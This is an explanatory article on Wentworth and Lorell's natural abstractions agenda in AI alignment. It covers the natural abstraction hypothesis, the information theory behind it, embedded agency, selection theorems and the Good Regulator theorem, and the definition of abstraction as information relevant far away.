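# The natural abstractions research agenda, 2019 to 2025

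## What the agenda set out to explain

The natural abstractions agenda is theoretical research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began it in 2019, and David Lorell later joined him as co-author. Its central questions are whether the structure of the world leads very different minds to roughly the same concepts, and whether those concepts can be defined mathematically.

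The standard example is an ideal gas, a box of molecules that bounce off one another without losing energy. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and a full description needs three numbers for each one's position and three more for its velocity. But predicting what the gas will do after a short while requires only its energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

The reason is chaos, in the mathematical sense that small errors grow exponentially. The molecules can be treated as billiard balls on a frictionless table. If a player aims one ball at another a distance L away and misjudges the direction by a small angle Δθ, the ball arrives off-centre by about L·Δθ. Since the centres of two balls of radius R are 2R apart when they touch, the second ball leaves with an angular error of about (L/2R)·Δθ. If the gaps are ten times a ball's diameter, each collision multiplies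 the error by ten, and an error of a billionth of a degree grows to a whole degree after nine collisions. Collisions conserve total energy, however, so an observer's initial uncertainty of one per cent about the total does not grow.

This can happen even in a deterministic world. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, the host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth where the uncertainty comes from if the laws of physics are deterministic. Wentworth replied with an example. Suppose a single number describes the system, and an observer can read its first ten binary digits. The first ten digits at the next step depend on the first eleven now, and those at the step after that depend on the first twelve. After a hundred steps, the visible state depends on initial digits that no ruler could have measured, so the observer can't predict it even though no information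 has vanished from the world.

Wentworth stresses in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that any real observer, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence, would start with some uncertainty about the molecules and end up with the same three quantities as the best summary available. The explanation depends mostly on the gas and hardly at all on the observer's mind.

A summary of this kind is an abstraction: it drops most of the information about a detailed system and still supports reliable predictions about some things. Physicists have described gases this way since the nineteenth century, and the agenda's hypothesis is that ordinary concepts have the same structure. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pointed out that six numbers give the position and orientation of a water bottle, which contains roughly a mole of particles. Filan added that a few more are needed if the lid can open. *Abstraction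 = Information at a Distance*, one of the early posts, uses the example of a computer. Someone who types "4+3" thinks of adding two numbers, because the exact voltages in the processor make no difference to what appears on the monitor. The gas is an easy case because physics supplies a short list of conserved quantities for it, whereas nobody has a comparable list for trees.

### The hypothesis

Wentworth gave the conjecture its usual wording in April 2021, in a post announcing a project to test it on LessWrong, the forum that carried most of this work. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page reproduces the wording. The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the claim that "our physical world abstracts well". For most systems, it holds, the information that matters "far away" is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself", so it can be described with far fewer numbers. The hypothesis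 also holds that these summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans", and that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn to use approximately the same ones. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three sub-claims, of which two are empirical and the third is more mathematical.

The hypothesis matters for alignment because people value trees and other people, not particle states, so a description of what people want has to refer to concepts that an AI system may not share. If the system does share them, and researchers can define them precisely, its builders could look for human concepts inside it instead of specifying human values in terms of physics.

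Wentworth had softened "exactly" by the time of the AXRP interview, where he claimed that natural abstractions are the ones humans use "for the most part". Filan raised whales as a counterexample, since people once counted them as fish and biologists no longer do. Wentworth allowed that some human concepts might not match natural abstractions, but did not think this was one of them. On this view, "fish" names a cluster of similar things, which can have a well-defined centre and shape without a sharp edge. Whales lie near the edge of the fish cluster and also in the mammal cluster. Persistent confusion among people who use a word would be the sign that its concept matches no natural abstraction.

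Filan also asked which minds the hypothesis covers, and Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question. That is a large gap in a claim about "a wide variety" of minds, and the hope for alignment depends on which minds are included. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, so they may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. The gas example does not resolve this objection. It shows that a summary of a gas can be independent of the observer, but not that the same holds for a concept that is partly about the observer.

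### Why convergence needs explaining

Two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and still have completely different internal parts. This is a standard philosophical reason to expect no convergence, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces it to W. V. Quine. Wentworth gave Filan the extreme case of a system that encrypts everything coming in and decrypts everything going out. Such a system can behave optimally while its internals look like noise. Good performance alone therefore does not require a mind to hold any particular concept.

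In practice, minds do seem to converge on similar concepts, and the puzzle is why. Perhaps Wentworth's favourite evidence is that a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures a million bits long (Wentworth said a megabyte and rounded). A rule for sorting them into apples and non-apples can give either answer for each picture, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A labelled example supplies at most one bit of information about which rule is right, so a learner with no prior leaning would need around 2^1,000,000 examples.

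A baby learning a word must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts. Natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from, but so could evolution, which might have given all human babies the same idiosyncratic list. In that case, humans would understand one another, but a machine would not understand them. The argument shows that learners need a strong prior, but not whether that prior comes from the world or the brain.

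Neural networks provide better evidence on that point. Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-interpretable structure that researchers find inside them, as well as grafting and merging, in which engineers combine parts of separately trained networks and the result still works. Neural networks are not built like brains, so agreement between the two is some evidence. It would be stronger if so many of those networks had not been trained on pictures and text made by people, which already reflect human concepts.

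In the slides for his Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth also argues that small summaries must be common for science to work the way it does. An experimenter timing a sled on a slope controls perhaps a dozen variables out of billions and gets the same speed each time. This seems right, but it supports only the first half of the hypothesis, because different minds could still pick different summaries even if useful small ones were everywhere.

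### The probability behind the definitions

Every version of the agenda's central definition uses the same few ideas from probability and information theory, and one toy example is enough to explain most of them. A drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random, without knowing which it is, and flips it twice.

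A **random variable** is a quantity with a probability for each value it might take. Call the first flip X₁, the second X₂, and the choice of coin Λ (the Greek letter lambda). The probabilities describe what an observer knows, and they apply even when the physics is deterministic, as with the billiard table.

A **latent variable** is one that a model includes to explain the observations, although nobody observes it directly. Here it is Λ, which the flipper has to infer from the heads and tails.

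**Conditional independence** means that two variables tell nothing further about each other once the value of a third is known. The two flips are not independent as they stand, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 50 to 82 per cent. Given the coin, though, they are:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For the heads-heavy coin, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the flips are independent given the coin's bias. Similarly, the molecular details of widely separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium are independent given the temperature. This is one reason temperature later became the standard example of what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent.

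**Entropy** measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of the heads-heavy coin has about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. Before any flips, the uncertainty about which coin came out of the drawer is 1 bit. One flip reduces it to about 0.47 bits.

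**Mutual information** is the number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The first flip gives about 0.32 bits of information about the second. Wentworth's example for Filan was to have Filan guess where the billiard balls are, have someone else measure their positions to the nanometre, and calculate how much information the guesses give about the measurements. The amount would be small.

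**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Someone who wrongly treats the two flips as unrelated will give each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25. The true probabilities are 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed result, so the divergence is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information between the flips, because mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that assumes the variables are independent.

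A **Bayes net** is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Statisticians mostly use one to build a distribution out of smaller pieces. The agenda's later proofs use them the other way round, as *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* explains: the distribution is already there, and the diagram is a claim about it that may be true or false. The diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ is the claim that

P(Λ, X₁, X₂) = P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

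which holds for the coins. A diagram with X₁ and X₂ and no arrow between them claims that the flips are independent, which is false, but false by a definite amount. Wentworth and Lorell count a distribution as satisfying a diagram to within an approximation error ε when the KL divergence between the real distribution and the factored one is at most ε bits. The coins satisfy the arrowless diagram to within 0.32 bits. It is easy to read too much into the arrows. A diagram does not claim that all of them are necessary, and a set of completely independent variables satisfies every diagram anyone could draw over it.

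Wentworth and Lorell write Y ← X → Y, with the same variable at both ends, to say that X determines Y. Formally, this means that Y is independent of itself given X, which is possible only if X leaves no uncertainty about Y. In the approximate version, the two copies of Y still always agree, so only terms where both take the same value y contribute. For those terms, the ratio of the real probability to the factored one is 1 / P(y | x). The average of its logarithm is H(Y | X), so "X determines Y to within ε" means that at most ε bits of uncertainty about Y remain after seeing X. For the coins, Λ ← X₁ → Λ holds to within 0.47 bits.

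Wentworth told Filan that a framework based on conditional independence is really bad at handling mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, which seem to be among the clearest examples of natural abstractions. Wentworth expected the ideas to extend to these concepts once someone found the right language, probably category theory, but did not have it in 2022.

### Timeline

Wentworth's first posts form a sequence called *Abstraction 2020*. Its stated aim was a theory of abstraction suited to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they model. The dates below come from LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* and *Abstraction* pages, except for the last, which comes from a listing of posts on LessWrong.

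| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2019 | Wentworth argues that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction |
| 6 December 2019 | The first post of *Abstraction 2020* appears |
| 19 March 2020 | *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* ties abstraction to what matters far away |
| 18 March 2021 | Wentworth presents chaos as a reason to expect small summaries in physical systems |
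| 6 April 2021 | Wentworth states the natural abstraction hypothesis and a plan to test it |
| 20 September 2021 | Wentworth reports on the project's progress |
| 13 February 2022 | Wentworth redefines abstractions as redundant information |
| 20 December 2022 | Wentworth proposes an approach based on minimal latent variables |
| 16 March 2023 | Outside researchers publish a long review of the claims and theorems |
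| 15 May 2023 | Wentworth offers the Lightcone Theorem as a possible better foundation |
| 27 December 2023 | Wentworth and Lorell set out the mathematics of natural latents |
| 7 June 2024 | A new post shows that natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures |
| 4 September 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell post their paper on when one agent's concepts translate into another's |
| 31 December 2025 | *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that the main focus has moved beyond natural latents |

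## Two starting points: embedded world-models and selection theorems

Wentworth came to abstraction through two lines of work on what an agent is. One began with a theoretical puzzle about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and the other began with bacteria and financial markets.

### A model that has to fit inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the puzzle with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The best theories of rational agency mostly describe agents like Alexei. Wentworth's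 argument responds to the part of the text about Emmy's models, *Embedded World-Models*, which was online by November 2018.

Emmy's size is a problem for the standard account of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and shifts probability away from those that fit the observations badly. Emmy is too small to store a complete description of even one world. Theorists usually assume that the true world is on the list, an assumption called realizability. Without it, the only guarantee left is a limit on how much worse the reasoner predicts than any hypothesis on its list. For a hypothesis with a starting probability of 1/1024, the limit is ten bits in total, because log₂ 1024 = 10. The reasoner's probabilities may still swing back and forth forever. Its estimates of latent variables may also be bad, which matters here because the agenda's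 later versions treat concepts as latent variables.

Emmy is also part of what she is modelling, so a complete model would have to contain a complete model of her. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders will look at the map and then deliberately build the road differently. No map can be accurate in that case, even with unlimited paper.

In practice, Emmy will have to think in terms of high-level objects such as tables and chairs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard probability theory has no good account of how high-level models relate to low-level ones, or what to do when they contradict each other.

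They also concede that an agent could, in a sense, be smaller than the world and still contain the right model of it. It might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out most of the consequences. Emmy would still need shortcuts in that case, but because she lacked computing power rather than storage. A theory based only on how much she can store would not explain that need.

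### The argument of August 2019

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He offered this as an intuition and did not try to prove it. He called the world the territory and any model of it a map. He started from the fact that an embedded agent's map is inside the territory and so must be smaller than it, just as a paper map of New York can't show every atom in the streets.

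A map smaller than its territory has to leave something out, unless the territory is so regular that a short description captures all of it, which Wentworth thought unlikely for most real systems. The map must still predict something to be useful, so embedded agents need abstraction. This does not yet show that abstraction is most of their problem.

Wentworth listed the questions that a theory would have to answer first:

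- Given a process that makes maps, which questions will its maps answer reliably? Someone might work this out by watching a cartographer.
- How does a question about the territory become a question about the map? "How far is Times Square from the Met?" becomes a distance between two symbols, multiplied by the scale.
- For a given territory, which kinds of question can a much smaller map answer? Things with branches and bark usually have leaves too, so a short description of "trees" goes a long way.
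- Given a territory and a set of questions, what is the smallest map that still answers them?
- Given a map and the questions it answers, which territories might it be a map of?
- How can someone use several maps together, as a builder must with a street map and a plan of the water mains?

The question about trees is an early form of at least the first half of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The list does not include the question of whether two mapmakers would draw the same map. By October 2019, however, Wentworth was arguing that some abstractions are natural regardless of the observer. His example was the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which track the average density and momentum in each small cell of fluid. The values in one cell can be predicted from those in the neighbouring cells and the general properties of the fluid. The fluid itself seems to determine how much information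 is worth keeping. If a physicist also tracks how skewed the particle speeds are, predicting that requires further statistics, which require others in turn. If the physicist leaves out the density of a few cells, the predictions for the rest go wrong.

Decision theory adds further requirements. An agent that maximises expected utility has to calculate the expectation from its map alone. It also needs to ask what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, even when it can tell from its own program that it won't. Wentworth concluded that both map and territory have to be causal models, and that a what-if question on the map has to match the same question in the territory. The agent also has to recognise which parts of the map represent its own computations. Wentworth set aside the old puzzles about agents who meet copies of themselves because he thought decision theorists could add them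 once they had abstraction on causal models.

Self-reference, where a map affects the territory it describes, is harder to handle. Wentworth imagined a troll in New York's transport department who watches Google's traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. Ordinary drivers also make the map wrong when they all take a route it shows as quiet. Google's mapmakers might do best to randomise their recommendations, as players do in many games. But a game needs payoffs, and it is unclear what the payoff for a map should be. Wentworth expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply it, which was a main reason for studying abstraction first. A theory of self-referential maps would also have to identify mapmakers in the territory, which is difficult without knowing what mapmaking is.

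Wentworth saw the remaining problems as versions of the same problem. An agent that improves how it makes maps has to carry over goals written in the old map's terms. An agent whose parts have their own goals needs a map that shows those parts and a computable way to find the mapmakers among them. People need the same things for alignment if they want to point an AI system at a human and have it work out what that human values.

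A commenter doubted that this order would work, because self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. Someone who maps a world that does not react can treat statements as true or false, but paradoxes of self-reference may call for a logic with different notions of truth. Probability could have a similar problem, since a forecaster who must randomise because the world reacts to the forecast is uncertain in a different way from someone guessing at a covered coin. If those are different kinds of probability, a definition of abstraction that works for worlds that do not react might be the wrong kind of definition.

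Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability, under some interpretation that nobody had yet found. His evidence was a puzzle in which someone rolls a 3 and a 5 on two dice, then wants to forget the total while remembering as much else as possible. Another commenter suggested picking a random pair that adds up to each of the other ten possible totals, then writing down all eleven pairs, including the real one. Wentworth added that each pair must be listed with the probability that its total had before the roll, so 5/36 for the pair that makes 8 and 1/36 for double six. The list then gives no information about the total, but still records that if the total was 8, the dice showed 3 and 5.

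Writing that note requires random choices, even though nothing in the world reacts to it. So randomness can enter a belief through forgetting alone, which supports Wentworth's position. But this doesn't settle the dispute, which was about whether this is the same randomness that the traffic map needs.

The two also disagreed about where to start in studying agents. The commenter wanted a theory of how agents learn, since a limited reasoner can't count on getting any single decision right and can only hope to improve. Wentworth wanted to begin with a system that takes in information once and acts once. He argued that people knew cats pursue goals long before anyone had heard of evolution, so it should be possible to describe an agent without describing the process that made it. The commenter thought easy results were more likely in the neglected direction, but advised Wentworth to continue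 if his approach was making progress.

A third objection came from another commenter, who noted that in games with hidden information, finding a near-optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as finding a near-optimal solution to the whole game. A map therefore has to take little computation to find, as well as being small and reliable. Wentworth's list did not include this condition, and he accepted that the point was relevant.

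### Bacteria and markets

The other line of work, on agents that already exist, led back to the processes that produce agents. Wentworth said on AXRP that he started with the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their equations for it describe an ordinary dynamical system, with no goals or beliefs.

For example, a cell searching for sugar has to follow the trend in the sugar level, because any single measurement at that scale is extremely noisy. Molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a regular rate. A separate mechanism returns the phosphate count to its baseline if the sugar level stays constant, so a high count means that the level is rising. The cell keeps swimming while the level rises, and when it falls the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in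 a random direction. It is natural to call the phosphate count a belief about the sugar. Wentworth wanted a method for deriving that description from the chemistry, and saw the same need with neural networks.

Wentworth was studying financial markets at around the same time. Economists already knew that a market in general has no utility function, though the coherence theorems suggest it ought to have one. These theorems imply, roughly, that anyone whose trades can't be exploited for a sure profit must act like a maximiser of expected utility, and markets are very hard to exploit. Suppose the traders in a market hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap Apple shares for Google shares depends on how they got there, and may be one to one or two to one. If the traders who like Apple got richer along the way, the price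 of Apple will be higher.

The coherence theorems relied on an unstated assumption that no such history matters. Without it, the natural description of a market is a committee of utility maximisers that rejects any arrangement if another would be better for some members and worse for none. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth notes that the proof covers only the case without probabilities and that the rest is conjecture.

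Both lines of work led to the question of abstraction for the same reason. Treating a bacterium or a market as an agent requires drawing a line around it, and physics contains no special barrier at that line. Wentworth thinks the agent is itself an abstraction and the line is its edge. Filan objected that although "agent" is a word, studying agents does not require studying the philosophy of language first. Wentworth granted this, since physicists defined force and mass without a theory of concepts, and agency might be just as easy to define. But researchers were not finding the definition quickly, and Wentworth reported that work on abstraction was already helping, so the case for studying abstraction first is mainly a bet about research strategy.

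### Selection theorems

Wentworth (2021) gave the work on existing agents its name in *Selection Theorems*, on 28 September 2021, and invited others to join it. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* had appeared just over two years earlier, and the natural abstraction hypothesis nearly six months earlier. Wentworth had already spent years using the strategy of taking a theorem about ideal agents, applying it to a real one, seeing where it fails and repairing it. Wentworth later told AXRP that the name was a bad one.

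A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will produce across a broad class of environments. The process might be evolution, the training of a neural network, or, in an example from *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an engineer who scraps some designs and keeps others. The theorem describes the agent's "type signature", a term from programming. *Selection Theorems* divides this into the agent's main components and how to represent them, what passes between those components and the environment, and how all of this relates to the underlying physical system. Most theorems assume some parts of the type signature and derive the rest.

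Many selection theorems don't mention selection. They only describe the best possible strategies, and the reader has to assume that selection will find them. The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting, is directly about selection. Suppose a gambler wins 60% of even-money bets. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, about 6.2 times the original after ten bets, but the chance of not being broke by then is 0.6%. The Kelly rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means staking a fifth of current wealth each time. In the long run this gives the fastest growth with probability 1, so gamblers who bet this way end up with the most money, even though there may be no deep reason to care about the logarithm of wealth.

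### A worked case: the Good Regulator theorem

The selection theorem closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis is about when an agent must contain a model of the world. It began with *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which has more than 1,700 citations according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby consider a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator sees S and follows the rule P(R | S) that minimizes the entropy of Z.

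Suppose the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome from each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action. R is then a function of S, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by "model".

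In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper. A regulator that sees S and just copies it to its output would count as a model. A commenter added that low entropy is not necessarily good, since a street cleaner who does nothing, so that the streets are always full of rubbish, would count as an excellent regulator.

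Wentworth's first repair replaces low entropy with high expected utility, and lets the regulator see only some evidence X about the state S. Two pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior P(S | X) pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. It behaves as if it had computed the posterior and discarded the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which later extended this repair to the low-entropy case Wentworth had left open, stresses that results of this sort show nothing about the regulator's internals except that they must produce its behaviour.

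To study the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth gave it a memory. The regulator observes X and stores something about it in the memory, M. It then receives more information, Y, which determines what task it faces, and chooses its action using both M and Y.

In the example of the drawer with two coins, a player takes out one coin without knowing which, flips it three times, and is then offered a bet on which coin it is. There are eight possible sequences of flips. If every bet is at even money, the player only needs to remember whether heads or tails came up more often. If some bets risk $20 to win $1, however, they are worthwhile only when the player is more than about 95% sure. Three heads make the heads-heavy coin 99.9% likely, while two heads and a tail make it 90% likely, so the player now has to remember which of these occurred. With bets like this on both coins, as well as the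 even-money ones, the player needs to remember the number of heads, from zero to three, but not their order, because each number corresponds to exactly one of the four possible posteriors.

Wentworth proved the general version under four conditions. The regulator acts optimally, its information arrives in stages, and it stores as little as it can. The last condition is that the tasks vary enough: for any two different posteriors, some Y must make the best action differ. A regulator that stored the same thing for both would then get one of those tasks wrong, so it has to store different things. Where two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, a distinction between them would waste memory. Hence

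M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′)

and the memory holds the posterior, neither more nor less, in some encoding.

The condition about varied tasks matters a great deal. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT found that a language model could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent street map. Its patchwork of local guesses was good enough while every street was open, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

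The other conditions are more worrying, since no real system is exactly optimal or wastes no memory. Later results rely on weaker assumptions. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that any agent able to generalise to many-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also proved that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

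### What convergence would need

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines a claim about the world with a claim about minds. In the case of a gas, the first claim is that energy, particle number and volume summarise it. The second is that selection, through evolution or training, will produce minds that store those three quantities in a form someone else could recognise. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that the abstractions in an environment and a mind's internal organisation must be defined separately, because otherwise it would be trivial that the second reflects the first.

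The repaired Good Regulator theorem explains why a system with little memory and many tasks would keep the useful summary and drop the rest. But it allows any encoding, so a system that encrypts its memory still satisfies it. It also takes S as given. The coin player remembers the number of heads because the bets are about the coin's bias, and a player who bet on the year stamped on the coin would have no reason to remember the flips. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether different minds in the same world arrive at the same S, which the theorem cannot settle. Wentworth seems to have seen the limitation. In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth called the work a side project and was more hopeful about finding out when a model matches a system's structure as well as its input and output.

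By 2022 Wentworth guessed that the missing ingredient was robustness. Selection might favour designs that still work after small changes to their parameters, or strategies that still work when the data shift a little, and Wentworth expected some combination of these two pressures to strongly favour natural abstractions. This is plausible, since an encrypted memory seems fragile, but Wentworth had not proved it.

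No selection theorem for abstractions existed when the programme got its name. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* covers six results or groups of results, including the Good Regulator theorem, the coherence theorems and the Kelly criterion, and none concerns which abstractions an agent will use. The agenda's later theorems did not provide one either. Even the 2025 result on translating concepts between agents assumes the agents already have certain latent variables instead of deriving them from selection.

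Part of the difficulty is that a theorem needs a definition. Wentworth described the same problem with modularity, the tendency of organisms and trained networks to consist of fairly separate parts. Researchers measured modularity with rough scores from graph theory, and Wentworth expected any theorem about the wrong notion of it to need strong assumptions and prove little. A theorem that selection favours natural abstractions would likewise need a definition of them that doesn't mention minds. Wentworth first tried to give one in December 2019, defining them as information that remains relevant far away.

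## Abstraction as information relevant far away

Wentworth first tried to define abstraction in terms of questions about a system, without reference to distance. *What is Abstraction?*, the opening post of *Abstraction 2020*, starts with a detailed model of a system and a set of questions about it, which Wentworth calls queries. An abstract model keeps exactly the information relevant to the queries. If L is the detailed model, the smallest abstract model amounts to a list of the probabilities P(Q | L), one for each query Q. For a gas, the queries might be about pressure or other large-scale measurements, and a few numbers are enough to answer them all.

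The queries are harder to identify in looser examples. In one, Wentworth tells a friend that he is going to play tennis. The sentence leaves out where, when and with whom, but it changes the probability that he will answer his phone in the next hour, or hit a fuzzy ball. The queries could be defined as everything whose probability the sentence changes, but Wentworth called this cheating. By that rule, any map is an abstraction of any territory, since its maker can always pick the questions that it happens to answer.

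In the post, Wentworth suggests that some abstractions are natural, in that large sets of queries about a territory all need roughly the same information. He took this to be a property of the territory, but commenters disagreed. One imagined people whose only goal is to maximise the number of DNA sequences whose MD5 hash, an effectively arbitrary number computed from the sequence, is prime. They would want a word for such sequences, but hardly anyone else would. What to leave out of a summary seems to depend on what someone wants, just as what music compression leaves out depends on the limits of human hearing.

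Wentworth replied that this was technically true but less important than it looks, because some compressed information is useful for far more goals than the rest. For example, writing DNA as a string of four letters helps a biologist, a detective and the prime-hunters. That seems right, but it only ranks abstractions by how many goals they serve. A definition would need a way to identify the most widely useful abstractions without first listing the goals.

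Many of the posts that followed were about causal models, diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. *Abstracting Causal Models*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Beckers and Halpern, had already given a series of increasingly strict definitions of when one causal model is an abstraction of another. Wentworth reviewed them in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. These definitions compare two existing models, whereas Wentworth wanted to start from only the detailed model and work out what its abstraction should be.

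### The condition

In March 2020, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* replaced the list of queries with a division of the world into near and far. Let X be a local set of variables, such as the voltages in the part of a processor that adds numbers. Draw a neighbourhood around X that includes X and whatever is close to it, and let Y be everything outside. A summary f(X) is an abstraction of X if

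P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

Someone who knows only the summary f(X) can predict everything far away, Y, as well as someone who knows X in full detail. In terms of mutual information, I(Y; f(X)) = I(Y; X).

X itself always meets this condition, so the interesting case is the smallest summary that does. That summary gives two states x and x′ the same value exactly when P(Y | x) = P(Y | x′). The memory in Wentworth's later repair of the Good Regulator theorem follows the same rule, but the theorem takes as given a state S that the regulator's tasks depend on. Here everything far away replaces S, and the definition doesn't mention an agent.

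Small summaries are possible because noisy variables lie between X and Y and wipe out most of the detail. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat every other star as a point, because only each star's total mass and centre of mass matter at that distance.

Whether a variable is relevant can depend on other variables. For example, a program might return one of two stored numbers, depending on a third. Wentworth handled this by averaging over everything inside the neighbourhood. Someone predicting what a monitor will display can average over the likely voltages in nearby wires, because the question is only about things far away.

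He later extended the condition to a whole system. If X₁, …, Xₙ are parts of it that are all far from one another, they are independent given their summaries:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | f₁(X₁), …, fₙ(Xₙ)) = P(X₁ | f₁(X₁)) · … · P(Xₙ | fₙ(Xₙ))

This is an early form of mediation, one half of the later definition of a natural latent.

The modeller still has to choose the neighbourhood. It might be a region of space, a stretch of time or a few steps in a causal graph, and Wentworth let the choice vary by application. This freedom allows some of the old cheating to return. The summary has to keep every detail that affects adjacent atoms if the neighbourhood contains only X, while an empty summary may be enough if it contains nearly the whole world. For a star, any sensible choice between these extremes probably gives much the same summary, but the definition does not guarantee this.

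### When someone intervenes

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring any. Planning therefore needs more than prediction. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, instead of observing it. The causal version of Wentworth's definition requires that

P(Y | do(f(X) = f\*), do(Yₛ = y\*)) = P(Y | do(X = x\*), do(Yₛ = y\*))

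for every detailed state x\* whose summary is f\*, and for every set of far-away variables Yₛ that someone might also set.

For example, someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can decide to reach a certain highway by noon and leave the streets of San Francisco for later. This works if those streets make no difference to the rest of the trip, whichever route the driver then chooses in Los Angeles. Wentworth's strictest version also covers a planner who only observes X while someone sets things far away:

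P(Y | f(X), do(Yₛ = y\*)) = P(Y | X, do(Yₛ = y\*))

### A resistor and a memory chip

Electrical circuits are a good test because engineers already describe them at several levels. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* starts with electric and magnetic fields and moves up to the lumped circuit abstraction, which approximates the fields with discrete components and wires. At this level, a resistor is just something that obeys V = IR, where V is the voltage across it, I is the current, and R is the resistance.

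Suppose a 5-volt battery charges a one-microfarad capacitor through a resistor with resistance R = 1,000 ohms. After a thousandth of a second, the capacitor is at about 3.2 volts. Let X be the positions and motions of all the particles in the resistor, and let Y be the state of the capacitor, which is separated from the resistor by wires and air. Knowing X exactly would hardly improve a prediction of Y made from R and the rest of the circuit diagram.

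Random thermal motion in the resistor makes the capacitor's voltage jitter by about 0.06 microvolts at room temperature, so the voltage does carry a little information about the particles. The 2020 condition requires exact equality, so even this textbook abstraction narrowly fails it. Later versions of the agenda's definition allow for approximation error.

The causal version also works for ordinary interventions. If an engineer swaps in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the capacitor reaches about 2.0 volts in the same time, whether the new part is carbon or coiled wire. But the condition covers every detailed state with the right summary, including very strange ones. Someone who could place each electron individually might crowd them all at one end, which would send a pulse down the wire that could not be predicted from R.

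Wentworth noticed the same problem with fluids, since nobody expects the usual equations to hold just after someone has pushed all the molecules in one small cell into its corner. He suggested a weaker condition, in which setting the summary means drawing a detailed state at random from those compatible with that summary. This makes states like the crowded electrons too improbable to matter in practice. It also makes the causal definition depend on a probability distribution over detailed states, even when the question is only about an action's effects.

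A commenter on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised a harder case, called rowhammer. Computer memory stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell, and programmers ignore the exact amount. *Stop! Hammer Time*, by Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, describes attacks in which a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory until electromagnetic interference between nearby cells flips a bit in an adjacent row, corrupting data. The commenter did not see how the definition should deal with leaks like this.

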